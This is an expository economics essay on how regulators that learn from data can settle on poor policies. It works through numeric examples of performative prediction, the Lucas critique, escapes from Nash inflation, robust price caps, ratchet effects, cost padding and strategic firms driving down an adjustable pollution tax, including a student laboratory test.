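A regulator can come to rest at a poor policy, and the data it collects there may give it no reason to move. Suppose the regulator wants revenue from the monopolist, but taxing has costs, such as enforcement, that rise with the square of the rate. Under a tax of t per unit, the firm sells q = (8 − t)/2 units. The regulator's score is

tq − kt²/2,

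where k measures how costly it is to impose the tax.

This regulator does not realise that the tax affects sales. Each period, it takes the latest sales figure as fixed and sets the tax that would maximise its score, t = q/k. With k = 1 and no tax at first, it sees sales of 4 and sets a tax of 4. Sales fall to 2, so it cuts the tax to 2. It then sets taxes of 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and gradually settles at 2.67.

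At that tax, the firm sells 2.67 units, and if sales were fixed at 2.67, the best tax would also be 2.67. The regulator now forecasts sales correctly every period, but it scores 3.56, while a constant tax of 2 would score 4. It tried a tax of 2 earlier and abandoned it because it expected a tax of 3 to score 4.5, but the actual score was 3.

Each round multiplies the gap between the tax and 8/(2k + 1) by −1/(2k). The tax therefore settles at 8/(2k + 1) if k is above ½, alternates between two values if k is exactly ½, and swings more and more widely if k is lower. Even when the tax settles, it is higher than the best tax, 4/(1 + k).

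| k | Where re-optimising leads | Score there | Best tax | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Swings between 0 and 10 | n/a | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | Alternates between two taxes | n/a | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 0.6 | 3.64 | 3.97 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 3.56 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.96 | 1 | 2 |

The regulator loses 1/(2k + 1)² of the best score by settling in the wrong place. The loss is about 2% when k is 3 and approaches 25% as k falls towards ½.

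### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data and repeat.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce. In the tax example with k = 1, the stable tax is 2.67 and the optimal tax is 2. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people adapt to a model after seeing it, the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The stable tax is the one the regulator would set if it and the firm moved at the same time.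 A regulator that keeps re-optimising as if sales were fixed therefore gives up the advantage of moving first.

Their main theorem says when retraining converges. It uses three numbers:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the policy changes by 1.
- γ is the least curvature that the regulator's objective has in the policy.
- β is the most that the marginal value of the policy can shift when either the policy or the data change by 1.

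Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. In the tax example, ε is ½, γ is k, and β is the larger of 1 and k, so the condition reduces to k > ½.

Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which retraining fails because one of the conditions does not hold. In one, a forecaster predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The best prediction is ½, but no prediction is stable. A firm whose price jumps at a tax threshold can make retraining fail in the same way.

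The paper that proves the theorem also shows that stable and optimal policies can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the objective can change when the data change by 1. If taxes in the example must lie between 0 and 8, this limit is 8/k. With k = 1 the limit is 8, which rules out no tax in the range, although the actual distance is only 0.67. The limit becomes useful when firms respond weakly or when the cost of taxing rises steeply.

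*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated adjustment can converge to the worst available policy. Suppose a regulator pays for s thousand charging points, up to a maximum of 4 thousand, and carmakers then sell x = 0.75s thousand electric cars. The regulator's score is sx − s²/2. If it takes the number of cars as fixed, its best choice is s = x. Starting from 4 thousand charging points, it sees 3 thousand cars and cuts back to 3 thousand points, then to 2.25 thousand, and so on towards zero. The convergence condition holds, since ε is 0.75 and both γ and β are 1. Yet zero charging points gives a score of 0, the lowest of any available policy, whereas keeping all 4 thousand would score 4.

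Better retraining methods do not solve this problem if they are still designed to reach a stable point. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) retrain on data from several earlier rounds and prove convergence for a broader class of problems. In the tax example, a regulator that averaged the last two sales figures would settle whenever k exceeded ¼, rather than ½. But with k = 0.3, it would settle at a tax of 5, when the best tax is 3.08, and lose 39% of the best score.

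To reach the optimum, the regulator has to know or estimate how sales respond to the tax (the response effect described earlier). That estimate can also be wrong.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that models estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another. Such models summarise how people behaved in the past, but people choose how to behave partly based on the policy they face and expect. A new policy therefore changes the relationships the models take as given.

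Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Many economists took it to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect, the trade-off disappears once they expect the higher inflation.

The monopolist with costly price changes can mislead a regulator in a similar way, because it doesn't change its price during short trial taxes and keeps selling 4 units. With k = 1, a regulator that expects the firm to respond the same way to a permanent tax sets the tax at 4 and expects a score of 8. But the firm raises its price to 8, sales fall to 2, and the score is zero. More short trials would only have made the regulator more confident in the wrong estimate.

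Evans and colleagues present ADAGE as an answer to the Lucas critique because its simulated agents adapt to each new policy. But if real firms learn differently from the simulated ones, the predicted response will still be wrong.

### Escape dynamics

A regulator that keeps updating a wrong model may not stay at its resting point. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) studies a government that learns about inflation and unemployment from its own data, giving more weight to recent years.

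In a simple version with round numbers, unemployment averages 5% and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. It wrongly thinks that expected inflation also lowers unemployment.

Suppose that people expect inflation of 5%. Actual inflation differs from that only by small accidents, which do surprise people, so the data fit the line

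unemployment = 10 − inflation.

If this line described every possible policy, 5% inflation would be the best choice, so the government chooses it. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the government's beliefs fit all the data that its own policy generates. But zero inflation would be better, because unemployment would still average 5% once people expected it. Cho and colleagues call this the Ramsey outcome, the one a government would choose if it could commit itself.

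The escape begins when a run of unusual shocks changes the estimated slope, say from −1 to −0.8. The government now thinks that inflation reduces unemployment by less, so it cuts inflation to about 4.4%. People expect the cut, so unemployment does not rise. The new data therefore combine lower inflation with the same unemployment, which flattens the estimated slope further. Each cut produces evidence for the next, and inflation falls quickly towards zero.

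By the end, the government wrongly believes that inflation has no effect on unemployment, though surprises still have one. With inflation steady near zero, accidents again account for most of its variation, and unexpectedly high inflation again lowers unemployment. As the data from the escape lose weight in the government's estimates, it comes to believe in its old trade-off again and inflation drifts back up. QuantEcon's online lecture *Escaping Nash Inflation* describes long spells near the Ramsey outcome between these returns.

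The tax example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the monopolist ignores brief fluctuations in the tax but responds fully to lasting changes. While the regulator keeps the tax near 2.67, the data contain only brief fluctuations, so sales appear not to respond. Then, by chance, sales are low in a few periods when the tax is high, and the regulator estimates that each unit of tax reduces sales by 0.1. With k = 1, it cuts the tax to 2.44. The cut lasts, so sales rise from 2.67 to 2.78, which is evidence of a response of 0.5 per unit of tax. The regulator keeps cutting until the tax reaches the optimum of 2. Once the tax is steady there, the evidence of a response gradually fades and the tax rises again.

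How often this happens depends on what the government believes before it sees the data. Sargent and Williams (2003), in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, show that the self-confirming equilibrium is unstable under some assumptions about how fast the coefficients in the government's model drift. QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* explains that disinflations then recur in a regular cycle instead of depending on rare shocks. The assumptions about drift also explain why earlier simulations by Sims and by Chung escaped high inflation and stayed near the Ramsey outcome.

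Escapes do not always improve outcomes. In *Escapist Policy Rules*, Bullard and Cho (2005) model a central bank that follows a standard interest-rate rule. They find that the economy can leave its equilibrium for a long period of very low interest rates and inflation, which resembles a liquidity trap. A sudden change in a regulator's results may therefore come from its own learning, even if the firms have not changed.

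### Robust monopoly regulation

Another approach is to choose a policy that needs much less information. Guo and Shmaya consider a regulator that knows only the highest value any buyer places on the product, written v̄. It judges a policy by its regret, here the shortfall from what it could have achieved with full information. They show that

regret = lost gains from trade + (1 − λ) × profit,

where λ is again the weight on profit. The regulator chooses the policy whose largest possible regret, over all demand curves and costs, is smallest.

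For a regulator that cares only about consumers, the answer is a price cap of v̄/2. Suppose that every buyer values the product at v̄ and the cap is c. If production is free, the firm charges c and keeps c per buyer that consumers could have had. If the firm has a fixed cost equal to c per buyer, it can at best break even and may shut down, which wastes v̄ − c per buyer. A lower cap reduces the first loss and increases the second, and the two are equal at v̄/2. If the regulator puts a positive weight λ on profit, the cap rises to v̄/(2 − λ).

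In the monopolist example, nobody will pay more than 10, so the cap is 5. The table shows how consumers would fare if the regulator knew more. The figures include any taxes consumers receive and subsidies they pay.

| What the regulator knows | Units sold | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it leaves the firm alone | 4 | 8 |
| The highest value, 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| The whole demand curve | 6 | 21 |
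| Demand, and that all costs from 0 to 4 are equally likely | 6 | 22 |
| Demand and the firm's cost | 8 | 32 |

The robust cap leaves consumers 19.5 worse off than full information would, even though the firm best-responds. Much of that loss arises because the regulator doesn't know demand. When the regulator knows the demand curve, Guo and Shmaya's policy pays the firm a fixed share of the total value that buyers get from the product. The share is one half if the regulator cares only about consumers.

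A regulator that values profit as much as consumers' gains worries instead that a monopolist will produce too little. Under the robust policy, it tops up the firm's price to v̄ on every unit sold, until the total subsidy reaches a limit. Without the limit, the firm could profit by making goods that cost more than they are worth to buyers. If it were guaranteed 10 per unit, for example, it would make a product that cost 9 even if buyers valued it at only 1.

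For the monopolist, the limit is about 20.6. The firm increases its output from 4 units to 4.54, and the total gain from trade rises from 24 to 26. With full information, a subsidy could have raised it to 32. The regulator accepts this smaller gain in return for a better worst case. Guo and Shmaya's results imply that, in a market of this size, the gain from trade can fall short of its maximum by up to 36.8 without regulation, but by no more than 20.6 with the capped subsidy.

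Spain's solar subsidies show why the limit matters. The government guaranteed producers an above-market price, and investment surged around 2007–2009. The subsidies cost as much as $26.4 billion, and the government suspended the scheme after a backlash from taxpayers. Germany reduced its guaranteed rates when capacity exceeded its targets. Guo and Shmaya compare this policy to a cap on the total subsidy.

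A regulator with some confidence in its model may not want to plan for every conceivable market. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra and colleagues combine a conjectured model with protection against the worst case. They find that regulating quantity works better than regulating price when the conjectured model implies large markups, but worse when demand is very uncertain.

These policies do not require the regulator to know costs or demand, but they rely on the firm maximising profit. Suppose that every buyer values the product at 10 and the firm's fixed cost is 4 per buyer. Under a cap of 5, the firm could earn 1 per buyer. If it shuts down by mistake, regret is 6 per buyer, more than the limit of 5 that the policy was supposed to ensure.

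### Planning for nearly best responses

Small mistakes by firms matter most when the regulator's policy leaves them almost indifferent between two choices. A 4.1% tax on the lowest fairness bracket is just enough to make firm A cut its price from 5.54 to 3.25. If firm A stayed at 5.54 by mistake, it would lose only about 0.001 per potential customer, but fairness would be 0.08 instead of 0.55.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, propose that the leader should prepare for any response that earns the follower within δ of its best payoff. The leader assumes the follower will choose whichever of these responses is worst for the leader, and picks the policy that does best on that assumption. A regulator using this approach does not need to know why a firm departs from the predicted response. The firm may have misread the rule or miscalculated, or its costs may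 differ slightly from what the regulator thinks.

If firm A may give up up to 0.05 per potential customer, or about 2% of its revenue, the regulator needs a tax of about 6% to rule out the old price. Even then, the firm could still charge up to about 3.76, which is nearly a best response, and fairness at that price is only 0.32. If the firm does best-respond, the higher rate makes no difference, because the firm charges 3.25 and pays no tax under either rate.

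A regulator usually has to give something up to protect itself against a wrong model of the firms. Suppose that a firm saves 10 by breaking a safety rule and pays a fine of 100 if an inspector catches it. Inspecting slightly more than 10% of the time is enough to deter a firm that best-responds. To deter a firm that might accept an expected loss of up to 2, the regulator has to inspect slightly more than 12% of the time, which is about a fifth more inspections.

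Gan and colleagues give a general limit on this cost. Put both players' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every action the follower has, the leader can find a strategy that makes that action better than any alternative by at least Δ. If δ is smaller than Δ, preparing for errors costs the leader at most

δ/Δ.

With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, for example, it gives up at most 0.1. The proof starts from the ordinary Stackelberg strategy and shifts a share δ/Δ of the leader's probability to the strategy that most strongly favours the intended response. That makes the intended response better than the others by at least δ, so the follower has no other nearly best response.

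Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader falls at least 0.25 short of the robust result if it either expects exact best responses or prepares for every possible response, however bad for the follower. Neither of these simpler approaches is therefore reliable. But finding the robust strategy can take much more computation. Even approximating it closely is NP-hard, and the time their exact method needs can double with each additional follower action.

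Random inspections are vulnerable to such errors because the regulator inspects just often enough to tip the firm's decision. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that, in almost all games with a finite number of actions, a leader is safe against sufficiently small errors if and only if its best commitment is a single definite action rather than a random choice. A regulator that picks a tax from a short list of rates is therefore less vulnerable to slight mistakes than one that relies on random audits.

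When competing firms have several possible equilibria under one policy, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) has the leader plan for the worst one, because all the firms may prefer to avoid the one the leader likes best. A small change in policy can also sharply change the set of equilibria, so a regulator that computes its policy only approximately may face a different set from the one it planned for.

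### When the regulator and the firm are both learning

A firm that is still learning will make mistakes for a while, and so will a regulator learning about the firm. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* that no pair of learning algorithms can guarantee that both players do as well on average as they would in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

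The proof uses two almost identical games. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell, and δ is a very small number.

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, and either 0 or 2δ |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain payoff is 0, the follower answers a₁ with b₁, so the leader should play a₁ and earn 0.6. If it is 2δ, the follower answers a₁ with b₂, so the leader should play a₂, which earns the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. The players see only noisy payoffs, so if δ is around 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, they cannot reliably tell the two games apart in 10,000 rounds.

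The leader would lose at least 0.1 per round by playing a₂ in one game, and the follower would lose almost 0.6 per round if the leader played a₁ in the other. Playing more rounds does not help, because for any number of rounds a small enough δ causes the same confusion. This happens because the follower's choice after a₁ hardly affects its own payoff but greatly affects the leader's. A tax that takes nearly all of a firm's profit would put a regulator in this position. The theorem does not establish which player loses, so a regulator indifferent to the firm's payoff has less reason to worry about it.

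Donahue and colleagues then set a more modest target, which compares each player with what it could achieve if the other made small errors. Some standard algorithms fail to meet even this target. If the leader tests its options while the follower is still trying out responses, it may commit to a bad option, and both players can lose a constant amount per round. The leader can avoid this by playing each action until the follower has mostly learned how to respond, discarding the results from that period, and only then starting to learn.

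Both players' total losses against the new target then grow roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, and no pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in general. Halving the average loss per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on which outcomes differ substantially, even if they disagree about which are better. If the firm best-responds from the beginning, the regulator gains nothing from the waiting period and has discarded useful data.

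## What happens when firms anticipate the regulator's next move?

In earlier examples, firms misled the regulator by accident because they were slow, mistaken or still learning. A strategic firm misleads the regulator on purpose, giving up some profit now to get a milder policy later. Its best method depends on the rule. Under a price cap that follows costs, the firm gains by looking expensive to run, while under a pollution tax that follows emissions, it gains by polluting less than it otherwise would.

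### A price cap that follows costs

Vogelsang and Finsinger (1979), in *A Regulatory Adjustment Process for Optimal Pricing by Multiproduct Monopoly Firms*, proposed a price cap that a regulator can set from the firm's accounts alone, without estimating demand or judging what the firm's costs ought to be. Each period, the firm may choose any prices at which the quantities sold last period would have brought in no more than last period's total cost. In a working paper of the same name, Vogelsang and Finsinger (1978) drew the "ironical conclusion" that regulatory commissions should fire their economists and that regulated firms would profit from hiring them.

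If the monopolist that sells 10 − p units at a cost of 2 each also has a fixed cost of 12 per period, it still charges 6 and sells 4 units without regulation, but its profit falls to 4. Its total cost is 20, or 5 per unit, so the rule allows a price of at most 5 in the next period.

| Period | Price | Units sold | Total cost | Profit | Next cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
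| 1 | 5 | 5 | 22 | 3 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 5.60 | 23.20 | 1.44 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 5.86 | 23.71 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 5.95 | 23.90 | 0.19 | 4.02 |

Each price cut equals last period's profit per unit, so the price keeps falling as long as the firm makes a profit. The price tends to 4, the lowest at which the firm can survive without a subsidy. At that price it sells 6 units, and its revenue of 24 just covers its cost.

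With several products, the rule leads to Ramsey prices, which give consumers the largest possible surplus while the firm breaks even. Mark-ups are higher on products whose buyers are less sensitive to price, because raising those prices loses fewer sales. De Fraja and Iozzi (2000), in *Short Term and Long Term Effects of Price Cap Regulation*, give an example with two products, each with demand of 1 − p at price p and a unit cost of 0.1. The firm also has a fixed cost of 0.05. At starting prices of 0.65 and 0.25, customers pay 0.415 for goods that cost 0.16 to make. The firm must then choose prices at which the same goods would sell for no more than 0.16 in total, and the most profitable ones are about 0.32 and 0.06. Because the two products have identical demand and costs, their prices approach the same value, 0.129, after more rounds.

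The result holds only if demand and technology stay the same and average cost does not rise when the firm makes more of everything. If the monopolist's unit cost rose from 2 to 3 after the price had reached 4, the cap would force it to lose 6 in the next period. The firm must also be myopic, meaning that it takes each cap as given and ignores how its choices affect the next one.

### When waste pays

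Sappington (1980), in *Strategic Firm Behavior under a Dynamic Regulatory Adjustment Process*, objected that a forward-looking firm has a reason to overspend. Suppose the monopolist wastes 1 in period 0. Its profit falls from 4 to 3, but its recorded cost rises to 21, so the next cap is 5.25 instead of 5. Later caps are higher too, because a higher price reduces sales and spreads the fixed cost over fewer units. Compared with not wasting, the firm earns 0.44 more in period 1, then 0.39, 0.18 and 0.07 more in the next three periods, and a little more after that. These gains total 1.11, so the firm gains from the waste unless it discounts future profit by more than about 5% per period.

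Waste is profitable for the firm because it slows the price cuts. In each period, the firm's profit after waste equals the next price cut times the number of units it currently sells. Without waste, the biggest cut comes at the start, when the firm sells only 4 units. Waste spreads the same total reduction over more periods, so more of it comes when the firm sells 5 or 6 units.

A firm that did not discount future profit would gain by wasting just enough to limit each price cut to 0.1. The price would then take about 20 periods to get close to 4, and the firm would waste about 46 in total to raise its total profit from 9.3 to 9.9. In each of the first eight periods, the sum of consumer surplus and profit would be lower than without regulation. Real firms discount the future and would waste much less, but Sappington concludes that under reasonable conditions the rule can leave society significantly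 worse off than no regulation. He adds that firms may also spend too much on research or on boosting demand, which an auditor would find harder to recognise as waste.

The regulator can remove the reward for waste by ignoring costs. De Fraja and Iozzi compare the rule with one by Timothy Brennan, under which last period's purchases may not cost more at the new prices than at the old ones. Wasted money no longer affects the cap, but nothing pushes the firm's profit towards zero. In their two-product example, prices settle at about 0.39 instead of 0.13. With a single product, the price would stay where it started.

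Vogelsang (1991), in *A Non-Bayesian Incentive Mechanism Using Two-Part Tariffs*, found a way to keep pushing profit down without rewarding waste. Customers pay a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. The total fee is the number of units sold last period multiplied by the price cut, minus last period's profit. If the monopolist keeps its price at 6, it has to refund its whole profit of 4. If it cuts the price to 4, it may charge fees of 2 × 4 − 4 = 4, which is the most it can earn that period. A myopic firm would then cut its price to 3, then 2.5, and so on towards its unit cost of 2, while total fees rise towards the fixed cost of 12. Consumers end up with a surplus of 20 after paying the fees, compared with 18 under the original rule. If the firm wastes 1, it can collect exactly 1 more in fees next period, so waste is unprofitable if it discounts the future at all. This argument assumes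 the fee does not drive customers away. Vogelsang notes that waste can become profitable again if the number of customers changes.

The firm can still manipulate the starting point. If it knows the scheme will begin next period, it can raise its price to 8 now. It then sells 2 units, breaks even and gives up a profit of 4. But its later price cuts start from a higher level, so its profits under the scheme total 12 instead of 5.3, ignoring discounting. Hesamzadeh, Ananduta and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Based Regulatory Mechanism for Tariff Design in District Heating and Cooling Networks*, criticise a later scheme in this tradition for relying on a base period that the firm can distort. Their own scheme ties each building's fee to what heating and cooling would cost it outside the network, using reference equipment that an auditor certifies, so nothing in the supplier's past can raise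 the fee. This works for heating because a building has a realistic alternative to the network, which few water customers have.

### The ratchet effect

A firm can also mislead the regulator without wasting anything, by hiding how low its costs are. Suppose the monopolist has no fixed cost and its unit cost is either 2 or 4. The regulator wants the price to equal the unit cost, and asks the firm what that cost is. If the firm's cost is 2 but it claims 4, it sells 6 units at a price of 4 and earns 12. If the game lasts one period, the regulator can get a truthful answer by paying 12 to any firm that reports a cost of 2.

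With two periods, a regulator that has learned the firm's true cost has no reason to pay it anything in the second period. The firm foresees this and demands 24 at the start. But a payment of 24 also attracts firms with a cost of 4. Such a firm could claim a cost of 2, lose 16 by selling 8 units at 2 below cost, keep the remaining 8 of the payment and close before the second period. If the regulator could commit to paying 12 in each period, a firm that tried this would lose 4 in the first period.

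When a firm performs well, the regulator demands more of it next time, so the firm is reluctant to reveal its abilities. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed it in 1985. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) summarise it as an agent producing too little in the first stage to avoid a more demanding schedule in the second. When the future matters enough and the regulator cannot commit to future terms, its best policy is often to let some low-cost firms keep pretending to have high costs. The regulator then learns less about costs than it could, and it may do better if it cannot observe them closely.

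Field evidence comes from Chile, where the regulator reviews electricity distributors' price caps every four years. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found that reported costs fell relative to revenue after price caps began, but that the strong reductions just after each review reversed as the next one approached. If a regulator sets prices for four years from the costs of a single year, an extra 1 of cost in that year can raise revenue by up to 1 in each of the next four. The incentive to inflate costs is much greater than under Vogelsang and Finsinger's rule, where wasting 1 returned 1.11 in total.

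Di Tella and Dyck call strategic behaviour a possible explanation, but the timing alone does not prove that firms padded their costs. Share prices provide further evidence. Unexpectedly high costs usually lowered a company's share price relative to the market, but during review periods they raised it. Investors apparently expected the higher costs to lead to higher regulated prices. The effects weakened over time. The firms reported the cost figures themselves, so the pattern could reflect extra spending or expenses shifted into the review year. Customers pay more in both cases, although shifting an expense wastes nothing in itself.

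### How firms can bring down a pollution tax

Under the pollution tax rule described earlier, a firm gains by appearing to need only a low tax to limit its emissions. Each period, the rule raises the tax by α for every unit of total emissions above the target of 48, and lowers it by α for every unit below. If the four firms are myopic and the tax settles, each emits 12 units at a tax of 2,400, which equals its marginal profit from emitting at 12 units.

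Now suppose that the firms look ahead. Starting from a steady tax of τ, one of them emits one unit less for a single period. It gives up marginal profit of R′ and saves τ in tax, so the cut costs it R′ − τ. In return, the tax falls by α and stays lower for as long as total emissions remain on target. The firm emits 12 units, so it saves 12α in every later period. At a discount rate of δ per period, that saving is worth 12α/δ today. The firm has no reason to cut further when its cost equals this gain, which gives a steady tax of

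τ = R′(X\*/N) − αX\*/(Nδ),

where X\* is the target and N the number of firms, or zero if the formula is negative. Karp and Livernois derived this result in 1994. The table applies it to the four firms.

| Discount rate per period | α = 75 | α = 12.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 2,100 | 2,376 |
| 10% | 0 | 900 | 2,280 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 2,160 |

A 50% discount rate would be very high even if each period lasted a year. At more ordinary rates, patient firms can eliminate the tax at both larger step sizes. They still emit 12 units each, because they know that emitting more would bring the tax back. So the regulator meets its target at the lowest possible cost but collects little or no revenue. Vossler and colleagues point out that a low tax may also weaken the incentive to invent cleaner technology.

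The outcome is less efficient when only some firms are strategic. After a strategic firm lowers the tax, myopic firms emit more, which pushes the tax back up and shortens the benefit. The table shows the steady outcomes that Vossler and colleagues calculate without discounting. The last column compares the pre-tax profit that firms give up with the minimum needed to meet the target.

| Strategic firms | Tax | Emissions of each strategic firm | Emissions of each myopic firm | Extra cost |
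|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12 | n/a | 0 |
| 3 | 240 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1,680 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 9% |
| 1 | 2,160 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 3% |
| 0 | 2,400 | n/a | 12 | 0 |

Total emissions are 48 in every row. A regulator that monitored only the total would not notice that one firm was barely cutting its emissions while the other three were cutting more than their share.

### A laboratory test with students

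Vossler and colleagues tested the tax on students at the University of Tennessee. Of the 160 they recruited, 128 played in the eight versions of the game, in groups of four. Each student chose an "output" between 0 and 24 every period, and the instructions did not mention pollution. After five periods without a tax, the groups played at least 20 more with one. The versions differed in the starting tax (1,200 or 3,600), the step size (75 or 12.5) and the tax base. Players paid the emissions tax on their own output, while each player paid the group-based tax at the full rate on the whole group's output. A regulator might use a group-based tax for farm runoff, which it cannot trace to individual farms.

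Average output in the last eight periods was 11.98 per player, almost exactly on the target of 12, and no version differed significantly from it. The average tax in those periods varied much more:

| Starting tax | Step size | Emissions tax | Group-based tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 75 | 1,216 | 619 |
| 3,600 | 75 | 1,477 | 848 |
| 1,200 | 12.5 | 1,168 | 997 |
| 3,600 | 12.5 | 2,510 | 1,293 |

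Myopic players would have ended up at 2,400 in all eight versions. Only one version came close, and the average was 1,266. The group-based tax ended lower, as the theory predicts, because a given reduction in the rate saves each player about four times as much.

Given the payoffs, some players might stay myopic even if they understand the game. The table shows what one player would earn over 20 periods under the emissions tax, with a starting tax of 1,200 and a step size of 75.

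| The other three players | Earnings if myopic | Earnings if strategic |
|---|---|---|
| All strategic | $23.14 | $21.44 |
| Two strategic | $15.49 | $18.54 |
| One strategic | $13.42 | $14.34 |
| None strategic | $12.48 | $12.91 |

If the other three players are all strategic, a player earns most by playing myopically and benefiting from the lower tax the others bring about. In every other case, a player earns more by being strategic, but if nobody else is, the gain is only 43 cents. A player could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort of working out the strategy. All four players would earn about $9 more if they switched together from myopic to strategic play.

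Vossler and colleagues argue that the design of the tax affected how many players looked ahead. They classified players as myopic if their choices followed the tax as those of a firm that did not look ahead would, or if they chose at least as much output as such a firm in the first taxed period. Of the 128 players, 67 were myopic. A low starting tax reduced the share of myopic players by about 40 percentage points.

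That estimate may be too high, because some students may have aimed for 12, a quarter of the group's target of 48. Their instructions included a sheet showing that the tax would not change if the group produced 48. In the first taxed period, a myopic player would choose 16 at a tax of 1,200 and 8 at a tax of 3,600. The second test would therefore classify a student who always chose 12 as strategic when the tax started low and as myopic when it started high. By the test based on behaviour throughout the game, a low starting tax reduced myopic play by only 13 points, and the evidence for any effect was weak. Groups that aimed for 12 would also have kept the tax near its starting level, as happened in both versions of the emissions tax that started at 1,200. But aiming for 12 cannot explain why the tax fell from 3,600 to 1,477 when the step size was large, so some players probably were cutting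 output to lower the tax.

### Commitment, longer reviews and slower updating

The most direct remedy is for the regulator to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Baron and Besanko showed in the 1980s that, when a firm's costs never change, the regulator does best by committing to repeat the policy it would choose for a single period, ignoring what it has learned about the firm. This limits what the regulator has to pay low-cost firms to report their costs truthfully, but experience never improves the policy. The commitment is also hard to keep, since after one period both sides may want to renegotiate. If the firm has shown that its cost is high, for example, the regulator can offer it a lower price and a payment that together leave both the firm and its customers better off. Firms that expect such offers have more reason to claim high costs.

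A regulator that cannot commit to a policy permanently may still be able to keep it fixed for several years. Suppose a firm can spend 3 once to save 1 a year. If the regulator lowers the price to match costs after one year, the firm loses money on the investment. If the next review is five years away, the firm makes a profit of 2. But customers then wait longer for the lower price. If Vogelsang and Finsinger's regulator reset the cap every four periods, the price would reach 4.14 in period 12 instead of period 3.

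Longer intervals also make padding more tempting if the regulator looks only at the last period before a review. In the same example, wasting 1 in that period would raise the price for four periods instead of one and return 4.4 instead of 1.1. If the regulator averaged costs over all four periods, the return would fall back to about 1.1, and the firm would have to wait longer for it, which makes waste less attractive. A regulator that lengthens its review period should therefore look at costs over the whole period.

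For the pollution tax, the equivalent remedy is a smaller step size. With α = 1 and a discount rate of 5%, strategic firms can lower the tax only from 2,400 to 2,160. But if the regulator starts with the wrong tax and the firms are myopic, correcting half the error takes 52 periods, or 52 years if the regulator adjusts the tax once a year.

This trade-off is less severe in large industries. With ten times as many firms, total emissions respond ten times as strongly to the tax, so the regulator can correct errors just as fast with a tenth of the step size. Each firm then has a tenth of the influence on the tax. If the regulator always uses the step size that would correct a myopic industry's error in one move, and the discount rate is 5%, four strategic firms would drive the tax to zero, 40 would bring it down to 600, and 400 only to 2,220. But a trade association that coordinated all 400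 would consider the whole industry's savings, and could again bring the tax to zero. Vossler and colleagues expect coordination to be harder in large industries, except where a handful of firms produce most of the pollution.

### Learning from a firm that looks ahead

These remedies all make the regulator learn less, or more slowly, and a well-known result about pricing suggests that this may be unavoidable. Suppose a seller offers the same item every round to one buyer, whose value for it is fixed at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. In a single round the best price is 96, which earns 32 on average because the buyer accepts it with probability one third. After a refusal, the seller would like to try 35. But then a buyer who values the item at 96 would wait for the lower price and gain 61. Albert and colleagues' No Learning Theorem states the general result that, if the buyer is patient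 and strategic, no pricing policy earns more than charging the best single-round price every time. Much of the research on learning in such games therefore assumes that buyers are myopic or less patient than sellers.

Albert and colleagues show that the theorem does not extend to leader-follower games in general. They first change the pricing example slightly, so that the seller may charge only 22, 40 or 61, or choose among these at random. The best fixed policy has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can earn 26.2 per round by charging 61 first, then keeping that price if the buyer accepts or offering an average price of 35 if the buyer refuses. Learning works because a buyer with a high value now loses money by pretending to have a lower one. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 by buying twice at 61, but would gain only 61 by refusing the first offer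 and buying at the lower average price.

In Albert and colleagues' general method, the leader (here, the regulator) plays its best fixed policy in every round except the last. It then switches to a policy designed for a particular group of followers (here, firms), but only if the follower has behaved like a member of that group throughout. To benefit from the switch, an outsider would have to choose an action that is worse for it in every earlier round, and with enough rounds it would lose more than it could gain. The method works only if some group responds to the fixed policy differently from all other followers and the leader has a better policy for that group. Albert and colleagues prove that if followers' payoffs are random, the probability that such a group exists approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows.

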